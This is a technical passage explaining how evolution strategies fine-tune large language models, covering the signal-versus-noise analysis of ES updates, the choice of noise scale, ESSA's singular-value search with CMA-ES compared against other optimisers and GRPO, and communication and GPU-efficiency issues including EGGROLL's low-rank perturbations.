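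Part of RandOpt's gain came from fixing the format of answers. With a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, it gained 19.0 percentage points from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions that the original had got wrong. A random change to the weights can easily alter how a model formats its answers, so high solution density does not show that many nearby models are better at mathematics. Gan and Isola also found that the gains from more guesses and larger models diminished, and they leave open whether guessing can produce skills far beyond those of the original model.

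These results are hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' measurements on the same model family and benchmark. In the table above, no copy of a model of any size improved at σ = 0.003, and at σ = 0.01 the 7-billion-weight model lost nearly all its accuracy. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.005 and found many good copies of large models. Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Gan and Isola counted a copy as good even if it only equalled the original. Their 3-billion-weight model also started from 79.8%, compared with 90% for Liang and colleagues, so it had more to gain from better formatting. Liang and colleagues also tested no model larger than 7 billion weights.

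### A small signal inside a large step

Even if good copies are common, ES moves along a weighted average of all the perturbations instead of adopting any one copy. This average is almost at right angles to the gradient. To explain how such a step can help, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits it into a signal, the part along the gradient, and noise, the part at right angles to it.

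Suppose the reward is linear in the parameters, with gradient g. Each perturbation then has a component u along the gradient, where u is a standard normal number, and a perpendicular component that doesn't affect the reward. The copy's reward differs from the original's by σ‖g‖u. Converting rewards to z-scores divides out σ‖g‖, so each copy's z-score is u, apart from sampling error.

The update multiplies each perturbation by its z-score, averages the results and multiplies by the learning rate α. Along the gradient, each copy contributes u × u, which is never negative and averages 1. Sideways, each copy contributes u times a random vector of length about √(d − 1). These vectors point in unrelated directions, so averaging N of them shrinks the total by a factor of √N. The expected sizes are therefore:

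signal = α

noise = α√((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal. At Qiu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0005, one step moves the model 0.0005 in the useful direction and 7.6 in irrelevant ones.

On a tilted plane, moving sideways, perpendicular to the slope, doesn't change the reward. Each step improves the reward by α‖g‖ on average, however many weights there are, and with 30 copies it improves the reward more than 99.9% of the time. The cosine of 1/15,000 in the original objection is correct, but it matters only if moving sideways lowers the reward.

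On a curved landscape it does some harm. Let Q be the matrix of downward curvature and tr Q its trace, which adds up the curvature over all directions. Adding random noise of size s to every weight then costs

½ s² tr Q

on average. For a perturbed copy, s is the noise scale σ, here 0.001. For the update, s is α/√N, or about 0.00009. Since the cost depends on the square of s, each copy loses about 120 times as much to curvature as the update does. If curvature lowers the average copy's score by 12 percentage points, it lowers the updated model's score by only 0.1, and the signal can easily make up for that.

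### Progress when every copy is worse

Because of this difference, a model can improve even when every copy made from it scores worse than it does. Dailey and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku for 500 steps, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. At every step, the copies and their unperturbed parent model all answered the same 800 problems. At first, a good share of the copies outscored the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero and stayed there, while the parent kept improving.

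To find out why, they took checkpoints from each run and tested 300 perturbed copies of each checkpoint at a range of noise scales. Noise spread out the original model's scores but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps of training, larger noise clearly lowered the average, and by step 500 on Sudoku, the copies at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed checkpoint.

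The scores of these worse copies were still useful. When Dailey and colleagues scaled the same perturbations down, those that had done relatively well at large sizes also tended to do relatively well at small sizes, where some beat the parent. A copy's score can therefore show that a direction is good even when the copy has moved too far along it.

They also tested whether the best copy alone explains the improvement from ES. At each step they took the best of the 30 perturbations, shrank it to the length of a normal ES update and applied it to the model. The model improved, but much less than with ordinary ES. The tilted-plane calculation gives a similar result. The best of 30 copies has a u of about 2.04, and shrinking its perturbation to the length of the update divides this by √30, leaving a signal of 0.37α. Averaging all 30 gives a signal of α for a step of the same length.

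The same reasoning explains why 30 copies may be enough. From each of several Sudoku checkpoints, Dailey and colleagues calculated 30 separate updates for each population size. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at a population of about 30, even though larger populations continued to shorten the updates. More copies reduce the noise but leave the signal at α, so they stop helping once the noise barely reduces the improvement.

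That plateau depends on keeping α fixed. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected gain from one step is approximately

αρ‖g‖ − (α²/2N) tr Q

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the signal that survives other disturbances. The best learning rate is Nρ‖g‖/tr Q, and with that rate the gain is proportional to N. A larger population can therefore justify larger steps, so 30 is not a general limit on how many copies are useful. Right-or-wrong rewards also set a minimum population, according to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), because perturbations with equal scores give no direction.

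### How large the noise should be

Reducing the noise σ can slow training even when it produces more copies that beat the parent. When Dailey and colleagues trained on Sudoku with σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025, more copies beat the parent than with σ = 0.001, but training made much less progress.

The reason lies in the jumps that greedy decoding leaves in the reward. When Dailey and colleagues moved the weights along a random line, accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than a normal perturbation. Their model treats these jumps as observation noise with standard deviation σ_ξ. The rewards of the copies then have three sources of variance:

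- the slope, which contributes σ²‖g‖²
- the curvature, which contributes ½σ⁴ tr(Q²)
- the observation noise, which contributes σ_ξ²

In a space with billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have almost the same length. If the reward curved equally in every direction, every perturbed copy would lose almost the same amount of reward, and subtracting the mean reward would remove that loss. Only uneven curvature makes some copies lose more than others, and tr(Q²), the sum of the squared curvatures, determines how large these differences are.

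The z-score divides by the total standard deviation, so the signal shrinks from α to

α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + ½σ² tr(Q²) + σ_ξ²/σ²)

A larger σ reduces the observation-noise term but increases the curvature term. To find the best value, write s for σ² and minimise ½s tr(Q²) + σ_ξ²/s. The slope of this expression is zero when s² = 2σ_ξ²/tr(Q²), so

best σ = (2σ_ξ² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

At this point curvature and observation noise contribute equally to the variance. Because of the fourth root, the best σ changes slowly, and should only double if σ_ξ quadruples. Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs followed this pattern, with worse results after 300 steps when σ was very small or very large.

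The best σ can easily be large enough to make every copy worse than the parent, because the update depends on the differences between copies, not on their average. But the formula also shows that part of the dimension objection still holds. The trace tr(Q²) sums contributions from every direction, so even slight curvature in billions of directions can require a smaller σ, which weakens the signal. ES can train billions of weights only if that sum stays small enough.

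Sarkar and colleagues asked how small the noise must be for ES to follow the ordinary gradient. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the reward is smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights, though it may be discontinuous further away. In a model with d parameters, a perturbation with noise scale σ has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, the perturbed copies get closer to the original model, and the expected ES update approaches the gradient there.

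If σ shrinks as fast as 1/√d, the update converges to a limit that can include the effects of third-order and higher odd derivatives. The second-order effects cancel because each perturbation is as likely as its opposite. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without bound. Sarkar and colleagues proved this with smooth cubic functions, on which the error is proportional to σ²d.

For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, so Qiu and colleagues' σ of 0.001 is 84 times larger. The theorem describes a trend as models grow and sets no exact limit for a particular model, so this does not place their runs in the divergent case. The theorem also concerns the average over all possible perturbations, and an update from 30 copies can be exactly right on average but still contain 15,000 times more noise than signal.

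The smoothness assumption is a larger problem for language models. Their reward changes in jumps and its ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere, so if σ were small enough for ES to reproduce that gradient, ES would have no signal to train on. Sarkar and colleagues' theorem fits smooth objectives better, though they also use it to justify the low-rank perturbations that make their version of ES faster.

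### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All these explanations assume that moving the weights in most directions does little damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that a fine-tuning update in a purely random direction does expected damage proportional to the average curvature, and is very unlikely to overlap much with any fixed low-dimensional set of sensitive directions. The paper uses this result as a baseline and argues that real fine-tuning often does more harm because its updates are not random. The noise in ES is much closer to the baseline, although it adds up to a large drift in the weights over many steps.

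Dailey and colleagues' argument does not require low-dimensional curvature. A step helps only if tr Q is small enough, whether that total comes from a few sharply curved directions or from billions of nearly flat ones. Their results suggest that the number of curved directions cannot be very small. In their model, when copies score on average three standard deviations below the parent, the effective number of curved directions is at least 18. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis as long as "a small number" can mean dozens or thousands.

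The findings conflict most clearly on whether ES needs perturbed copies that outperform the parent model. Liang and colleagues argue that ES succeeds because a small population reliably includes some of these copies, and Gan and Isola's guessing method depends on them. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, however, the model kept improving for long periods without any. Such copies may help explain the first steps, when many of them appear, but they cannot explain the later steps. The best-of-30 test also shows that averaging contributes much more than selection.

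Liang and colleagues suggest reducing σ during training to limit random wandering, because the noise in their model's updates is proportional to σ. But z-scored rewards fix the length of each update, so reducing σ would leave the wandering unchanged and could weaken the signal. Reducing α or increasing N would reduce the wandering in both models.

Much of this evidence comes from closely connected researchers. Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen co-wrote the original ES paper, Liang and colleagues' paper, and Dailey and colleagues' paper. Yulu Gan also worked on the original paper. However, Dailey and colleagues note that another group independently derived the same formulas for the average update and its variance.

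The explanations also differ in how much they depend on pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in pretrained models, and Liang and colleagues tested models that had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Gan and Isola's account depends most directly on pretraining. RandOpt achieved almost nothing on untrained networks of any size, did not help a 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2, and began to give large gains only at about 1.5 billion weights. In a toy experiment with simple curves, good solutions were common near the starting weights only after the network was pretrained on several kinds of curve. Without pretraining, good solutions were too far away. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted straight lines almost perfectly, so guessing did not help.

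Dailey and colleagues' mechanism does not need pretraining. When they trained a small image network from random weights on handwritten digits, it also improved while its copies did worse. But that network had 60,000 weights and they used 16 copies, so the noise was only about 61 times the signal. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining a language model with ES required large populations, and they tested up to 1,048,576 copies per step. A population of 30 has worked for billions of weights only when the model had already done most of its learning in pretraining.

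## Searching a few thousand parameters instead of billions

When ES changes every weight at random, almost all of each step goes in directions that don't help increase the reward. ESSA avoids most of this waste by adjusting only the strength of changes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already made. For a 7-billion-weight model, that leaves about 1,800 numbers to search, few enough for CMA-ES, which doesn't work with millions. Korotyshova and colleagues also replace ESSA's components one at a time in the revised version of their paper, and find that replacing CMA-ES matters least.

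### From LoRA corrections to a short list

ESSA begins with SFT on a small set of example answers, about 1,500 for GSM8K. This step trains a LoRA correction for each of four attention matrices in every layer. Each correction is the product BA of two smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at rank 8, B has eight columns, A has eight rows, and together they contain 65,536 numbers.

ESSA then applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to each of the two factors. SVD writes any matrix X as

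X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the singular values, are non-negative. An input along the first column of V comes out along the first column of U, scaled by the first singular value, and the same holds for the other columns.

ESSA then freezes U and V and changes only the singular values. Each correction has two rank-8 factors with eight singular values each, so it has 16 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with four corrected matrices each, which makes 28 × 4 × 16 = 1,792 adjustable numbers in all.

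Multiplying the factors back together shows what such a search can reach. With primes marking the values that ESSA changes, the correction is

B′A′ = U_B (Σ′_B K Σ′_A) V_Aᵀ, where K = V_BᵀU_A

U_B, K and V_A stay fixed after SFT, so the correction to each matrix acts on the same eight input directions and produces output in the same eight output directions. ESSA can strengthen or weaken any of these directions but cannot add a new one.

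### How CMA-ES searches

One generation of ESSA runs as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws a population of candidates, 96 by default. Each is a list of offsets to the singular values.
2. For each candidate, a GPU adds the offsets, rebuilds both factors of every correction and adds their product to the model's original weights.
3. The resulting model answers a random batch of prompts, 100 in the GSM8K runs, and its average score becomes the candidate's reward.
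4. The machines exchange random seeds and rewards. Each machine then rebuilds the whole population from the seeds and carries out the same CMA-ES update.

CMA-ES draws every candidate from a bell curve with three adjustable parts:

candidate = m + σ × (random draw with covariance C)

The mean m is the current best guess, the step size σ sets how far candidates spread around it, and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the spread. ESSA starts σ at 0.32.

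After each generation, the mean moves to a weighted average of the better half of the candidates. The weights depend only on rank, so one extreme score cannot dominate. With four candidates, Hansen's default formula would give the best a weight of 0.80, the second 0.20 and the others zero.

The algorithm sets σ using a running sum of the mean's recent moves, called the evolution path. If successive moves point in similar directions, the path grows longer than a random walk would, and σ rises, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance. If the moves cancel out, the path stays short and σ falls.

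The covariance matrix changes most slowly. Leaving out a refinement that also uses the worst candidates, the update is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

where p is a second evolution path, yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate in units of σ, wᵢ is that candidate's weight, and c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates. Here Σ is an ordinary sum. Each product y yᵀ stretches the bell curve along the line of y, so similar steps become more likely in the next generation. On a smooth quadratic surface, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the curvature matrix. The search then takes long steps where the surface is nearly flat and short ones where it bends sharply, and a long narrow ridge becomes as easy to climb as a round hill.

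For 1,792 numbers, C has 1.6 million separate entries, which any computer can store but which are harder to learn. Hansen estimates that the main part of the update needs roughly n²/μ_eff generations, where n is the number of values searched and μ_eff is the effective number of candidates in the average, usually about a quarter of the population. With n = 1,792 and 96 candidates, that is more than 130,000 generations.

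### Simpler searches do as well

Korotyshova and colleagues compared five search methods on the same singular values, using Qwen2.5-7B at rank 16, which doubles their number to 3,584. Every method used 441,600 model answers for GSM8K (46 generations of 96 candidates) and 4.6 million for the harder MATH500 test (160 generations). The figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
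|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before the search | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| Plain ES | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| Augmented random search | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| CMA-ES, as in ESSA | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Random search | 84.2% | 63.6% |
| MeZO | 82.6% | 47.2% |

The plain ES used here adds noise equally in every direction throughout the search. Augmented random search, a 2018 method by Mania, Guy and Recht, tests each perturbation and its opposite, then updates the parameters along each perturbation in proportion to the difference between the two scores. Both methods beat CMA-ES on both tests.

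Hansen's formulas suggest that learning a shape brought no benefit because CMA-ES barely learned one. At the default learning rates, 160 generations replace less than 0.1% of the starting covariance matrix when n is 3,584. Hansen notes that a long run of similar steps can speed up the learning on some simple functions, but the bell curve must have stayed almost round over most of the 3,584 dimensions. Even the step size needs more than 100 generations to respond fully. In these runs CMA-ES was close to a plain ES, and its lower scores may come from its settings.

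CMA-ES did start faster. After 21 generations of training for MATH500, it scored 73.2% on held-out validation problems, compared with 70.2% for plain ES and 51.6% for augmented random search. By generation 160, CMA-ES had fallen to 70.6% and plain ES to 69.4%, while augmented random search had risen to 72.8%. Plain ES trailed CMA-ES at both points, so its lead on the MATH500 test may not be reliable. Korotyshova and colleagues keep CMA-ES as a practical default because it makes early progress and needs little tuning.

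MeZO's result is harder to explain. Like augmented random search, it compares each perturbation with its opposite, yet it gained only 5 points on MATH500 while augmented random search gained 33. Korotyshova and colleagues list 96 candidates per step for every method, including MeZO, which normally follows one pair at a time instead of averaging many. If MeZO did average them, the gap must come from something other than a lack of averaging, such as the size of its steps.

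Even random search, which in its usual form just keeps the best candidate found so far, gained 22 points on MATH500. So most of ESSA's improvement seems to come from scoring many candidates in a small space near a good starting point, and little or none from adapting the covariance.

### Gradients in the same small space

The small search space might make the task easy for any method, including one that uses gradients. To test this, Korotyshova and colleagues used GRPO to train only the singular values of Qwen2.5-7B, running each experiment for eight hours on eight GPUs. ESSA, at rank 2 with 24 candidates per generation, reached 72.3% on MATH500. GRPO's best results were 42.2% at rank 2, 32.2% at rank 4, 48.8% at rank 8 and 51.0% at rank 16, from starting points of 40% to 42%. Korotyshova and colleagues conclude that restricting a gradient method to the same parameters does not reproduce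 ESSA's result.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The two methods had equal time, but ESSA generated 1.08 million answers and GRPO between 205,000 and 246,000. At every rank, GRPO did best with the highest of the nine learning rates tried, so a higher one might have done better. Some of the failures also look like a technical fault. Accuracy was exactly zero with the three lowest learning rates at rank 2 and the six lowest at rank 4, but a very low learning rate should leave a model almost unchanged, with accuracy around 40%.

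Gradient-based training can also succeed with far fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters. On harder mathematics benchmarks, they recovered 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters as usual. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, which suggests that training on rewards requires unusually small changes, whichever optimiser makes them.

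*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of search more fairly. GRPO and a gradient-free method, Bayesian optimisation, searched the same coordinates and generated the same number of answers. The coordinates were of the type that Morris and colleagues introduced. They are a few coefficients, shared by all layers, that control fixed random combinations of each weight matrix's strongest singular directions. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

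With four parameters, Bayesian optimisation beat GRPO by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH500, averaged over four base models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and used about 30% of GRPO's training computation. That lead is much smaller than the 20 or 30 points in ESSA's experiment. It suggests that search without gradients can match or slightly beat gradient-based training in a very small space, and that GRPO's collapse on ESSA's singular values was due more to that particular set-up than to the use of gradients.

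### How much SFT contributes

ESSA takes its directions from SFT, so Korotyshova and colleagues tested whether random directions would also work. They started from the fine-tuned model and added corrections in random perpendicular directions, all at zero strength, then used CMA-ES to search over the strengths. The test used Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8 on GSM8K, with 96 candidates and only 37 generations, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

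The test score rose from 77.7% to 82.3% with random directions and to 83.8% with SFT directions, so random directions gave three quarters of the gain that SFT directions did. The 1.5-point difference is about 20 of the 1,319 test problems and could be due to chance, though the model also learned faster with the SFT directions and scored 3.2 points higher on validation problems.

The amount of SFT also had little effect on accuracy after ESSA. Korotyshova and colleagues trained five starting models for MATH500 on between 5% and 100% of their 3,600 SFT examples. Before ESSA, the models' accuracy ranged from 39.5% to 50.1%, and the model trained on the fewest examples, about 180, scored highest. After ESSA, all five scored between 69.9% and 72.8%.

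Without SFT, ESSA still improved the base model but never caught up with runs that began from SFT. One reason may be that one factor of an untrained LoRA correction is all zeros, and a matrix of zeros has no meaningful singular directions. SFT on a different task still helped. Fine-tuning a model to follow strict formatting rules gave ESSA a fairly good start on general answer quality, but the reverse worked less well, since a model doesn't learn the formatting rules from general answers.

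A toy experiment shows the same dependence more clearly. Korotyshova and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on the handwritten digits 0 to 5, then adapted it to 6 to 9 by changing only ten singular values. ESSA improved about as fast as ordinary gradient descent when the singular directions came from earlier training, but much more slowly when the weights were random.

The other limit is rank, because some tasks may need changes in more directions than a low-rank correction contains, and adjusting its singular values cannot add directions. In four of five combinations of model and task, ESSA did best at ranks 2 to 8, and at rank 2 it searches only 448 numbers. These results are encouraging, but a higher rank also makes the search harder, so low ranks could do best even on tasks that need more directions. All five combinations also used mathematics or instruction following, which the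 models could already partly do.

### Other ways to shrink the search

Jin, Liu and Tang ran ES directly on LoRA matrices in 2024, without reducing them to singular values. Sarkar and colleagues describe this as one of several forward-only methods with reported results comparable to full fine-tuning, though on supervised tasks. *EvoPref* (2026) also searches LoRA weights, but it evolves a varied population of models instead of updating a single average. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes EvoPref as keeping 32 sets of LoRA weights for Llama-3-8B, each with about 7.4 million parameters, and swapping blocks between them over 200 generations. EvoPref selects for both reward and variety of behaviour, so it produces many usable models instead of the one that ESSA produces.

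Evolution strategies can also work without a small search space. Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA on Countdown with Qiu and colleagues' method, which perturbs every weight. Using Qwen2.5-7B, 48 candidates and 200 problems per candidate, the two methods improved at about the same rate. The full-weight method might have improved faster with a higher learning rate, since it ran at 0.0001, a fifth of the value Qiu and colleagues chose. The stronger case for ESSA's small space may be practical, because it combines easily with parallel machines and 4-bit weights.

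Some researchers leave the weights alone and search for a continuous prompt, a series of vectors that is placed before the user's text and need not correspond to real words. For RoBERTa-large, 50 such vectors contain 51,200 numbers. Black-Box Tuning (Sun et al., 2022) uses CMA-ES to search a random subspace of these, typically of 500 dimensions.

Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, examined whether such a subspace contains the best prompts. They calculated gradients at 5,000 random prompts and estimated that these varied in only about 250 independent ways, regardless of prompt length. But a fixed, randomly chosen subspace may not contain all of them. When the prompt had five vectors, few enough for CMA-ES to search in full, the full search reached a lower training loss than the search within a random subspace on all seven language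 tasks.

Lower training loss did not bring better answers on new examples. Cai and colleagues trained on only 16 examples per class. For longer prompts, they replaced CMA-ES with a simpler ES that could search the full space. The simpler ES matched Black-Box Tuning's training loss on most tasks but did worse on test data. It overtook Black-Box Tuning only after they added a term that rewarded putting more probability on the permitted answers.

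## Running the search in parallel

The candidates in an ES step do not depend on one another, so a hundred machines can each test one at the same time and then exchange very little data. Inside a data centre, most of the measured speed comes from keeping each GPU busier, although advocates emphasise the reduced communication.

### A seed and a score

When several machines train one model with gradients, each computes a gradient from its own share of the answers. The machines must average these gradients, which have one number per weight, before they update the weights. In ES, each candidate contributes its noise multiplied by its score to the update. The noise also has one number per weight, but any machine can rebuild it from the seed, so the machines only have to send a seed and a score for each candidate.

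Salimans and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2017. Their machines shared random seeds before training and then exchanged only scores. Each machine regenerated every candidate's noise from the seeds, multiplied it by that candidate's score, and added the results to its own weights. Because all the machines did the same calculation, they finished each step with the same weights without sending them to each other.

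In ESSA, each candidate's seed and score take 32 bits each, or 8 bytes together, so 128 candidates need about 1 KB per step. If all the weights of a 32-billion-weight model are trained, the gradient takes 64 GB at 16 bits per number. With LoRA, rank-16 corrections to the model's attention matrices contain a few tens of millions of numbers, so the gradient takes less than 100 MB.

How much this matters depends on the network. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) puts ordinary internet links at hundreds of megabits per second and data-centre links at hundreds of gigabits. Ignoring delays, one transfer takes roughly:

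| Data | Size | At 400 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 seeds and scores | 1 KB | under a microsecond | 0.08 milliseconds |
| LoRA gradient | 80 MB | 2 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| Full gradient | 64 GB | 1.3 seconds | 85 minutes |

Korotyshova and colleagues give a formula for the full-gradient case. If G GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, averaging a gradient of M bytes takes

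2M(G − 1) / (G × bandwidth)

Adding GPUs shortens the rest of the step, but the time spent exchanging gradients rises towards 2M/bandwidth, where M is the size of the gradients. For 64 GB at 400 gigabits per second, that limit is 2.6 seconds. Generating the answers can take minutes, so in a good data centre exchanging even full gradients need not take up most of the step, unless the algorithm makes many updates from each batch of answers.

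The small messages in ES also require extra computation, because each machine has to rebuild every candidate's noise. With 128 candidates and 32 billion weights, each machine would have to draw about 4 trillion random numbers, and adding machines would not reduce that figure. Salimans and colleagues kept a large block of random numbers in memory and took each perturbation from a random position in it. Rebuilding then took only a small fraction of the time, even with 1,440 workers, but their networks were tiny by today's standards. ESSA needs little computation for this step because it searches far fewer numbers. At rank 16 on Qwen2.5-32B it adjusts only 8,192, so the noise for all 128 candidates comes to about a million random numbers.

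Some programs give up the saving in communication by sending the weights themselves. In Qiu and colleagues' code, the main process sends the new weights to all the others, and *DART-ES* (2026), a later variant, also synchronises the weights after each step. For a 7-billion-weight model, each process must receive 14 GB at every step, which is reasonable among the GPUs of one machine but would be very slow over the internet.

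### ESSA on 16 to 128 GPUs

Korotyshova and colleagues timed ESSA against LoRA-GRPO, a version of GRPO that trains only LoRA corrections, on Qwen2.5-32B. Both methods started from the same SFT model, which scored 63.1% on MATH500, and trained it until it scored 83.5%. The last two columns show the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | ESSA, minutes | LoRA-GRPO, minutes | ESSA, GPU-hours | LoRA-GRPO, GPU-hours |
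|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 | 394 | 55 | 105 |
| 32 | 111 | 210 | 59 | 112 |
| 64 | 31 | 178 | 33 | 190 |
| 128 | 20 | 153 | 42 | 326 |

ESSA was 1.9 times faster on 16 GPUs and 7.8 times faster on 128. Its own time fell by a factor of more than ten with eight times as many GPUs, which is better than perfect scaling, so something besides the extra hardware must have helped.

The number of steps seems to explain it. On 16 GPUs ESSA generated 622,592 answers, which is 19 steps of 32,768. On 128 GPUs Korotyshova and colleagues measured an average of 236 seconds per step, so 20 minutes allows only about five. The same calculation gives LoRA-GRPO 50 steps on 16 GPUs and about 25 on 128. The settings were the same at every scale, so the number of steps needed should not depend on the number of GPUs. The point at which each run first crossed the target may have been due to chance, and the table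 has only one time for each combination. The 7.8-fold figure is therefore less reliable than the twofold advantage on 16 and 32 GPUs.

Korotyshova and colleagues also measured what the 128 GPUs did during a step, averaged over 20 steps of each method:

| Part of the step | ESSA, seconds | LoRA-GRPO, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 189.3 | 187.8 |
| Scoring answers | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Further forward passes | – | 69.5 |
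| Backward pass | – | 36.9 |
| Exchanging gradients | – | 30.5 |
| Building and loading candidates | 5.6 | – |
| Updating the search or the weights | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Coordination and waiting | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| **Whole step** | **236.2** | **361.1** |

The further forward passes compute the probabilities that GRPO needs from the model being trained, its previous version and the frozen reference model. These passes and the backward pass account for most of the difference in step time between the two methods. Exchanging gradients took about 30 seconds, only 8.5% of the LoRA-GRPO step. Without it, the step would still have taken 331 seconds, 40% longer than ESSA's. A data-centre network needs far less than 30 seconds to move LoRA gradients, so much of that time probably went on other delays.

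The most important row of the table is the first, where ESSA generated 32,768 answers in almost the same time that LoRA-GRPO took to generate 4,096. ESSA had each GPU answer 256 prompts with one candidate, while LoRA-GRPO split 512 prompts, with eight answers each, among all 128 GPUs, or 32 answers per GPU. A GPU can often generate 256 answers in about the same time as 32, because it only has to read the model's weights from memory once to add a token to every answer, however many there are.

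LoRA-GRPO could also have used the spare capacity. Korotyshova and colleagues kept its batch at 512 prompts throughout and did not try other sizes on 128 GPUs. They say the result describes this configuration, not the best scaling LoRA-GRPO could achieve. With eight times as many prompts, it would have generated as many answers as ESSA, perhaps in similar time. But the passes after generation would have taken longer, and a batch eight times larger rarely cuts the number of steps by a factor of eight. A well-chosen batch would probably have narrowed the gap, though by how much is unknown.

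### Many perturbations on one GPU

ESSA fills a GPU by testing one candidate on hundreds of prompts. The same number of answers would give ES more information about the space of weights if each came from a different candidate, but full-size perturbations make this very slow.

The reason is arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a GPU does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that an Nvidia H100 must do roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its processors from waiting for data, because it can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes in that time.

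Suppose a layer multiplies B inputs by one m × m weight matrix. That takes 2Bm² operations. At 2 bytes per number, the GPU moves 2m² bytes for the matrix and 4Bm for the inputs and outputs, so the intensity is

Bm / (m + 2B)

With m = 8,192, a batch of 324 inputs reaches 300 operations per byte. If each input instead has its own perturbed matrix, the GPU must read B matrices, and the intensity becomes

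m / (m + 2)

This is below 1 operation per byte however large the batch, so the GPU can use at most about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Reusing each perturbation, as Qiu and colleagues do, solves the problem. With 200 answers per copy, a layer of this size would reach about 190 operations per byte. But the GPU can then test only a few perturbations in the time it could have tested hundreds.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning), gives each candidate noise with a simpler structure. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, it draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and uses

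E = (1/√r) ABᵀ

as the perturbation. For an 8,192 × 8,192 layer with r = 1, that takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. If M is the layer's unperturbed weight matrix and u is one input, written as a row of numbers, the perturbed layer computes

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term uses the same matrix M for every candidate, so the GPU can process all of them in one large, efficient multiplication. Only the second term differs between candidates. With r = 1, uB is a single number, and the GPU multiplies the vector A by it. For a layer of this size, the second term adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic. A batch of 352 inputs is then enough to reach 300 operations per byte, even if all 352 have different perturbations. Software that serves many LoRA versions of one model at once uses the same identity.

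### Why the update is not low-rank

Each EGGROLL perturbation is low-rank, but the update built from them usually is not. A rank-1 matrix ABᵀ turns every input into some multiple of the same vector A, so it can change a layer's output in only one direction. The update is a weighted sum,

f₁A₁B₁ᵀ + f₂A₂B₂ᵀ + … + f_N A_N B_Nᵀ

where the f's are the scores. Random vectors almost never line up, so each new term adds another direction until the matrix has no more to add. In the smallest case, the rank-1 matrices [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1] add up to the identity matrix, which has rank 2. In general the rank of the sum is the smallest of Nr, m and n.

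With r = 1, a population of 30 would therefore change each layer in only 30 directions per step, and a full-rank update to an 8,192 × 8,192 layer would need 8,192 candidates. Nr was large enough for full-rank updates in all of Sarkar and colleagues' main experiments. Smaller populations could still cover the space over many steps because each step draws new directions, whereas ESSA keeps the directions from SFT.

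The GPU can compute this sum without building each perturbation separately. With r = 1, it stacks all the A vectors into one matrix and all the B vectors into another, scales the rows of the first by the scores, and multiplies the two. This also greatly reduces the computation each machine needs to rebuild the other machines' noise.

EGGROLL applies the bell-curve formula to low-rank noise, although that noise does not follow a bell curve exactly. With r = 1, each entry is the product of two random numbers, so extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/r when the reward is bounded. They also compared EGGROLL with ordinary ES on 16 games and control tasks, using small networks. EGGROLL did better on seven, about equally well on seven and worse on two. These results suggest that the approximation does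 little harm, at least on small networks.

EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the throughput of ordinary batched inference, and Sarkar and colleagues report that it trained more than a hundred times faster than full-size noise at large population sizes. They timed a single 8,192-wide linear layer on one GPU, with batches of up to 1,024 and noise generated in advance. Generating the noise during the pass is slower, but low-rank noise is small enough to store beforehand. A complete language model also uses time and memory for its record of earlier tokens, so 91% is better treated as an upper limit for a whole training run.

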